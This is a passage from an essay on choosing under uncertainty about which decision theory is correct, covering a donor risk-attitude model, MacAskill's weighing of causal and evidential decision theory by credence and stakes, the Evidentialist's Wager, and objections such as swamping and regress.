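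In a newer model that Rethink Priorities published in 2026, changing only a donor's attitude to risk can redirect all her money. *How the Donor Compass model works*, also by Rethink Priorities, gives the example of a donor who has $10 million, cares only about humans and gives some weight to the distant future. The model allocates all the money to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund, if she maximises expected value, but all of it to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, if she is sceptical of extremely good outcomes.

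| Fund | Expected value | Sceptical of extremely good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The sceptical rule gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then less and less, and none by the 99.9th. Nearly all of Sentinel Bio's expected benefit comes from the outcomes the rule discounts. The rule doesn't discount extremely bad outcomes in the same way, which helps explain why the fund's score becomes hugely negative instead of small. Beckstead and Thomas's version, which ignores both extremes, could give a different answer. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the 2.5% cut-off as a judgement call and acknowledges that another threshold would have produced different results.

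In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophe prevention. Its model includes eight attitudes to risk, and the organisation argues that giving everything to one cause would require far more confidence about risk and values than anyone should have.

Some conclusions hold under all or nearly all of these rules. In Duffy's calculations, giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than doing nothing under every rule she reports. Cage-free campaigns fail that test only at the highest level of one kind of risk aversion, and they usually do more than ten times as much good as the foundation. That comparison assumes that hens can suffer a good deal compared with humans, and the ratio falls below ten to one with much lower estimates. The safer projects against catastrophe do well under several rules, but not if the donor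 is even moderately averse to making no difference. The conclusion that malaria nets are worth buying is therefore robust, but whether they are the best use of the money depends on the donor's attitude to risk as well as their values.

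## Choosing while the right theory is unknown

A donor who can't decide how to treat risk still has to do something with her money, and a person facing Newcomb's boxes still has to take one or both. Decision-theoretic uncertainty is doubt about which decision theory is correct, rather than about the facts. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in that state, one of which implies that people who think EDT is probably false should often follow it anyway.

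### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule is to follow the theory one finds most likely. This avoids any comparison between theories, but the advice depends on how finely one divides them. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.4 in CDT, 0.35 in EDT and 0.25 in FDT. CDT is the most likely, so she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although she is 60% confident that she should take only one. If she then learns that causal decision theorists disagree among themselves and splits her 0.4 between two versions of CDT, EDT becomes the most likely theory and she takes one box. Both versions of CDT still recommend taking both boxes, so her confidence in each act hasn't changed.

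She could instead choose the act most likely to be right, which is one-boxing however she counts. Or she could look for an act that every serious theory permits. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues describe a case where this works in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. The visible box is empty, and the opaque box holds $1 million if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take it alone. Under CDT it makes no difference whether you also take the empty box, while under EDT taking it costs an expected $980,000. Even someone 90% confident in CDT has nothing to lose by leaving the empty box. In the original Newcomb problem, however, CDT requires taking both boxes and EDT requires taking only the opaque one, so no act is permitted by both.

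### Weighing by credence and stakes

In 1993 Nozick pointed out that people's judgements about Newcomb's problem change with the size of the prizes. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, adapts two of Nozick's examples, both with a perfect predictor:

- The visible box holds a stick of gum. The opaque box holds the means to save a million children if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and is otherwise empty.
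- The visible box holds the means to save a million children. The opaque box holds the means to save another million, plus a stick of gum, if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and is otherwise empty.

MacAskill thinks it is clearly right to take one box when the visible box holds only gum, and both boxes when the visible box would save a million children. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases and CDT recommends taking both, so neither theory fits both judgements. But the cases differ in how much is at stake under each theory. In the gum case, taking both boxes loses a million lives if EDT is correct, while taking one box loses only a stick of gum if CDT is correct. In the other case, these stakes are reversed.

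MacAskill therefore proposes weighing each theory's valuation of an act by one's credence in the theory. When there are two acts and two theories, this means following EDT if

credence in EDT × stakes under EDT > credence in CDT × stakes under CDT,

where the stakes under a theory are the difference between the expected values it gives the two acts.

Nozick also gave each theory a weight, but the weight measured how much legitimate force the theory has, not how likely it is to be correct. He thought neither theory was adequate alone. MacAskill objects that this leaves the weights unexplained, whereas people already have credences. He also imagines facing both examples at once, with four boxes. Taking one box from the gum pair and both from the other pair gives up only a stick of gum, whichever theory is correct. Following one theory for both pairs risks a million lives if the other theory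 is correct. MacAskill concludes that the mixed choice is the sensible one for an uncertain person, even though she knows that both CDT and EDT rule it out. On Nozick's view, the mixed choice is what the correct theory recommends.

Some philosophers say that your uncertainty about decision theories doesn't affect what you should do, and that you should just do what the correct theory recommends. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a story about a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5. If lives depend on your choice, not buying it seems reckless. But whichever theory is correct, buying the book and then acting rightly is $5 worse than acting rightly straight away. So buying it makes sense only if what you should do depends partly on your uncertainty. The story doesn't show that multiplying credences by stakes is the right way to take uncertainty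 into account.

### Mixed intuitions and the case for CDT

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that weighing theories makes sense of intuitions that otherwise seem to conflict. Many people think that Susan should smoke in the lesion case, as CDT recommends, and that Paul should leave the psychopath button alone, as EDT recommends. The same figures for these cases as before give the following thresholds:

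| Case | Stakes under EDT | Stakes under CDT | Credence in EDT above which one should follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | 170 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Psychopath Button | 94.5 | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| Newcomb's problem | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| XOR blackmail | $999,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |

Someone with a credence of 5% in EDT and 95% in CDT would conclude that Susan should smoke and Paul shouldn't press. This fits common intuitions better than Joyce's account of deliberation, which permits Paul to press. But only credences in EDT between 4.5% and 5.6% give both answers, and those limits depend on invented utilities. The same person should also pay the blackmailer who writes about termites, which many people think is foolish, so weighing the theories explains only some common intuitions.

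MacAskill tests the explanation by changing the stakes. Suppose the lesion makes people burst into flames on their 35th birthday, and Susan, who turns 35 tomorrow, has only a passing wish to smoke. He thinks she clearly shouldn't, although smoking still wouldn't harm her. A causalist might suspect that readers can't quite believe the act has no effect. MacAskill replies that he would still take one box in the gum example if the gum were replaced by the lives of 10,000 children. Even then, taking one box is also right under CDT if he is more than 1% confident that his choice affects the opaque box, so his reply rules out only a suspicion fainter than that.

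MacAskill then uses weighing to defend CDT. In the usual Newcomb problem the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one, so the appeal of one-boxing may show only that people give EDT a little credence. In a fairer test, the visible box would hold $10 and the opaque box up to $20. With a perfect predictor, the two choices then differ by $10 under each theory. MacAskill, once a committed one-boxer, feels almost no inclination to take one box here. The inclination begins when the hidden prize is about twenty times the visible one, the ratio at which someone with a 5% credence in EDT would be indifferent.

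This suggests that one-boxing intuitions are weaker evidence for EDT than they seem. But the figure comes from one person's reactions, and it measures at most his credence in EDT, not how much credence EDT deserves. MacAskill and colleagues report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher under EDT, so he isn't the only one sensitive to the stakes. People who half-believed that their choice affected the money might show the same pattern.

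### The Evidentialist's Wager

With Aron Vallinder, Caspar Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Johannes Treutlein, MacAskill later used weighing to argue that altruists should usually act as EDT recommends, even if CDT is more likely to be correct. The Evidentialist's Wager has five premises:

1. Well-informed specialists disagree, so nobody should be certain of CDT, and EDT deserves some credence.
2. A person who is uncertain between theories should hedge, which means following the theory with much higher stakes unless it is much less likely.
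3. We can compare the stakes, because both theories use the same values for outcomes.
4. Many other agents face similar choices and decide much as you do. Under EDT, your choice is evidence about theirs, which raises the stakes. Under CDT, it makes no difference to theirs.
5. You are altruistic, so you care about what those agents achieve as well as what you achieve yourself.

Their main example is a medical version of Newcomb's problem. The visible box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and none if she expected you to take both. Each dose saves a life.

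Suppose first that the predictor is perfect and you are the only chooser. Under EDT, taking one box is worth ten lives and taking both is worth one, so nine lives are at stake. Under CDT, only the visible dose is at stake. If c is your credence in EDT and the rest is in CDT, you should take one box when

c × 9 > (1 − c) × 1,

which simplifies to c > 0.1. You can therefore be almost 90% confident that CDT is correct and still have more reason to take one box.

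Now suppose there are 1,000 choosers, including you, who face the same boxes and are certain to choose alike. The stakes under EDT rise to 9,000 lives, while under CDT they stay at one life. The threshold falls to 1 in 9,001, or about 0.01%.

Even a weak correlation can be enough if it holds with many agents. MacAskill and colleagues consider a 99% reliable predictor and a chooser whose credence in EDT is only 1%. If her one-boxing makes each of 1,025 other agents one percentage point more likely to one-box, one-boxing becomes the better choice given her uncertainty. They think numbers like this are conservative, since by one estimate Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. They extend the argument to FDT, but it applies less broadly there because FDT counts only choices that depend on the same procedure as the chooser's.

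Few people will ever face a predictor who puts medicine in boxes, so the wager matters in practice only if EDT and CDT conflict in more ordinary choices, as they may in voting. If voting costs $10 and the evidential benefit is $50, the stakes are $40 under EDT and $9.99 under CDT. Weighing these stakes by one's credence in each theory then favours voting if one's credence in EDT is above about 20%. This threshold is much higher than in the medical case because the voter counts only her own gains and losses.

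If the wager works, doubt about a theory is not a sufficient reason to ignore it. Someone with a credence of 5% in EDT can reasonably say that one-boxing is probably irrational. With 1,000 correlated choosers, she should still take one box, because there is a 5% chance that taking both would be a mistake with 9,000 lives at stake. Likewise, a committed evidentialist should take both boxes when far more is at stake under CDT, such as when the visible box would save a million children.

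### Whether the theories share a scale

People who are uncertain about ethics find it hard to compare stakes across theories. Suppose someone is undecided between a theory that requires her to push one man off a bridge to save five people and a theory that forbids it. Neither theory specifies how many lives would equal the wrong of pushing him. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two difficulties. Moral theories may have different conceptions of value, which leaves no common quantity to measure. Even when they share a conception, multiplying all of one theory's numbers by a thousand would not change what it recommends but would greatly increase its influence on the combined total.

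EDT and CDT largely avoid both difficulties. Neither specifies what the chooser should value, so she can use her own values with both, and a life saved counts the same under each. The theories differ only in the probabilities they assign to the outcomes.

A critic might object that this scale favours EDT from the start. Total and average utilitarianism, which aim at the most total welfare and the highest average welfare, raise a similar problem. If we give them equal stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will have vastly higher stakes in any populous world. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also favour CDT. Suppose you have an evil twin who always chooses as you do, plays for half as much money, and gives his winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as yours does good. Under EDT, his winnings cancel half the value of yours, so the stakes fall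 by half, while under CDT they stay the same.

A causalist could still object that news about lives elsewhere is no reason to act, however many lives there are, but this is true only if CDT is correct, and weighing the theories also allows for the possibility that it isn't. Makins proposes measuring stakes by how much a person would want each option, supposing a given theory is true. Someone who wouldn't care a thousand times as much about 9,000 distant lives as about nine could then give the wager less weight. But the wager is meant for altruists who value every life equally, and they couldn't discount it this way.

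### Agents whose choices do harm

Some correlations would count against taking one box. Distant agents might tend to take both boxes when you take one, or they might choose as you do but use the doses to harm people, like the evil twin. If the good and bad effects were equally large, they would cancel out, but MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If the bad effects were larger, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT than under CDT.

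But EDT uses the chooser's expectations, not the true numbers. If she has no idea whether helpful or harmful agents are more common, the two possibilities cancel out in her calculation, however uneven the real numbers are. The wager therefore works only if she has some reason to expect more of one kind.

One such reason is that the chooser herself is a known case of an agent who reasons as she does and shares her values. Another is that evolved creatures probably tend to prefer happiness to suffering, whatever else they disagree about. A third is Oesterheld's point that the members of a large group can't all do the opposite of one another.

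Even a small imbalance could be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 perfectly correlated choosers, and she expects 510 to use the doses as she would and 490 to do equal harm with them. The difference of 20 puts 180 lives at stake under EDT, so the threshold is about 0.6%. If the numbers were reversed, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Nobody can estimate such proportions to within a few percentage points, so she may be confident that the stakes are high under EDT without knowing which act it favours.

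### XOR blackmail and a credence of zero

A critic might instead deny that EDT deserves any credence. In XOR blackmail, EDT recommends paying $1,000 merely because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. If this shows that EDT is false, we should give it zero credence, and the size of the stakes no longer matters.

If Briggs is right that every decision rule has counterexamples, one counterexample can't justify giving a rule zero credence. Rejecting ordinary EDT also wouldn't rule out similar theories. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies theories as evidential, causal or functional, and by whether they are updateless. The six resulting theories include an updateless form of EDT. Like FDT, it recommends refusing the blackmailer but still taking one box in the medical case. To escape the wager with 1,000 perfectly correlated choosers,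 the critic would need a combined credence in these theories of less than about 0.01%.

The case is more troubling for the weighing rule. A homeowner who weighs EDT against CDT should pay if her credence in EDT is above 0.1%. A defender of the rule could call $1,000 a reasonable price for insurance against a $1,000,000 mistake, but the rule also lets the blackmailer collect from people who are 99% sure that paying is pointless. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to doubt that multiplying credences by stakes is always right, even if uncertainty about the theories should have some effect on her choice.

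### Unlikely theories with enormous stakes

More generally, a rule that responds to stakes can let a very unlikely theory decide what one should do if enough is at stake under it. Makins calls this swamping and points out that it comes from the same feature that makes the rule attractive. If the medical case involved 10¹⁶ perfectly correlated choosers, a credence of about 1 in 10¹⁷ in EDT would justify one-boxing, and hardly anyone who considered the theory at all could have a lower credence.

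The problem resembles fanaticism, and Baker argues that the usual remedies for fanaticism don't carry over. Limiting how valuable an outcome can be doesn't help, because a person who weighs theories may give some credence to a theory without such a limit, and that theory's stakes can still outweigh the others'. Rescaling the theories so that their valuations have the same spread is another remedy, but Baker objects that it makes the rule insensitive to stakes. For example, if we rescaled separately for each choice between two acts, we would be back to always following the theory we found most probable.

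A better reply is that the wager doesn't depend on tiny credences. About a fifth of specialists in the 2020 survey favoured one-boxing, so a credence of 5% in theories that recommend it is not far-fetched. One can consistently act on a 5% chance of saving 9,000 lives while refusing to act on a chance of 1 in 10¹⁷. This requires a cut-off, which brings its own difficulties, but it can be set far below 5%.

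An infinite universe makes the calculation harder. There may be infinitely many copies of you, in which case both one-boxing and two-boxing are evidence that infinitely many people will be saved. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the acts within larger and larger regions around the chooser. If helpful correlations outnumber harmful ones in every large enough region, the stakes under EDT grow without limit, and any non-zero credence in EDT is eventually enough to favour one-boxing. But this method can rank two worlds differently even if they contain the same people, all equally well off, just because those people live in different places. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and think that every view about infinite amounts of value has serious difficulties.

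### Whether the weighing rule is itself causal or evidential

A person who weighs theories also has to decide whether to use her present credences in them or her credences conditional on each act. This repeats the dispute between CDT and EDT at a higher level. The two methods nearly always agree, because acts are seldom evidence about which decision theory is correct.

MacAskill constructs a case where they disagree. Sophie has a credence of 51% in EDT and 49% in CDT. The visible box would save a million lives, and the opaque box, if full, would save 2 million. She is almost certain that it is full, but if she took both boxes she would be almost certain that it had been empty. Taking one box is therefore worth about 2 million lives on either theory, while taking both is worth about 1 million under EDT and 3 million under CDT. Sophie also believes that what typical people do shows which theory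 is correct, and that she is typical. If she took both boxes, her credence in CDT would rise to 60%. In millions of lives, taking both boxes is then worth:

- 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, if she weighs causally
- 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.2, if she weighs evidentially

One-boxing is worth 2 either way, so causal weighing favours one box and evidential weighing favours both. If Sophie weighs evidentially, she can expect to save about a million fewer lives. MacAskill uses this result against evidentialists who appeal to the wealth of one-boxers, since here the evidential method foreseeably does worse. But Sophie has to treat her own behaviour as evidence about a philosophical truth, so the example only weakly supports CDT in ordinary Newcomb problems.

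Sophie may also be unsure which method of weighing is right. She then needs a rule for choosing between methods, and she may be unsure about that rule too. Sepielli examines this regress for moral theories in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*. If people can guide their actions only by rules they are certain of, they may never reach a rule they can use.

Sepielli replies that everyone who wants rules to guide action faces this problem, including people who are uncertain only about facts, because they too can doubt the rule for dealing with their uncertainty. He also thinks the rules at higher levels will probably converge on the same act. Even if they don't, they may all exclude some of the same options. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that the regress ends under certain conditions.

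Those conditions don't always hold. MacAskill describes a person who, at every level, has a credence of 18/23 in a risk-neutral rule and 5/23 in a risk-averse one. The recommended act alternates from one level to the next without end, and he concludes that no act is then uniquely the most rational. That seems acceptable for an unusual combination of credences, but the regress could also affect the wager. MacAskill and colleagues admit that one can't rule out simply following the most likely theory, and they call the regress a major challenge that they have not solved. They therefore defend only the conditional claim that if people should hedge, altruists should mostly act as EDT recommends.

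### Robust and reversible choices

A less demanding way to deal with the uncertainty is to look for an act that does well under every theory, even if it is best under none. MacAskill compares this to a doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has. Two of her drugs each cure one disease completely but kill a patient who has the other, while a third nearly cures both. She should give the third, although she knows it isn't the best drug for the disease the patient has. A donor who can't settle her attitude to risk might likewise divide her money between charities that do well on different assumptions. She would still have to judge how much worse than the best an acceptable option can be, which requires a rough comparison of stakes.

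She can also avoid irreversible steps while she might still learn more. How much this is worth depends on whether the new information could change her choice. Consider the medical case with a perfect predictor, a single chooser and a 5% credence in EDT. Weighing favours taking both boxes. If she could first learn which theory is correct, she would have a 5% chance of switching and saving nine more lives, so the information is worth up to 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 lives. With 1,000 correlated choosers, she would take one box anyway, and a 95% chance of learning that she could safely take the extra dose is worth 0.95 lives. She should not wait in either case if the delay would lose a life.

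Waiting can be worth far more when a mistake would be permanent. MacAskill supposes that we are 80% confident that adding people to the world is bad and 20% confident that it is equally good, and that 2 × 10¹⁴ people will live in the future if humanity survives. On those figures alone, we should want humanity to end now, but suppose that 300 years of research would settle the question. Waiting would add about 3 × 10¹⁰ lives, with an 80% chance that adding them is bad, so the expected loss is 2.4 × 10¹⁰. There is a 20% chance of discovering that survival is good, which gives an expected gain of 4 × 10¹³, more than 1,600 times the expected loss. Even if the research might be inconclusive, a chance of about 1% that people would change their minds would still make the expected gain much larger than the expected loss. The argument assumes that later generations would act on what they learned.

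Philosophers' views on Newcomb's problem changed little between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, so new information about decision theory may be slow to arrive. Someone who postpones a choice until theorists agree may in effect be deciding never to make it.

Delay does damage when the opportunity to act will disappear or the harm is already happening. Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will destroy humanity in 20 years. A $1 million device could deflect it, but only if we build it immediately, so waiting for better evidence would have the same effect as deciding not to build it. Similarly, a voter who is still weighing EDT against CDT when the polls close has abstained, and patients may die if their doctor puts off treatment to study the theory of hedging.

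Sometimes the theories agree only for a limited time. For example, CDT and EDT both recommend committing to one-boxing before the predictor examines you, but they disagree afterwards. A person who delays committing because she is unsure which theory is right loses her only chance to do what both recommend.
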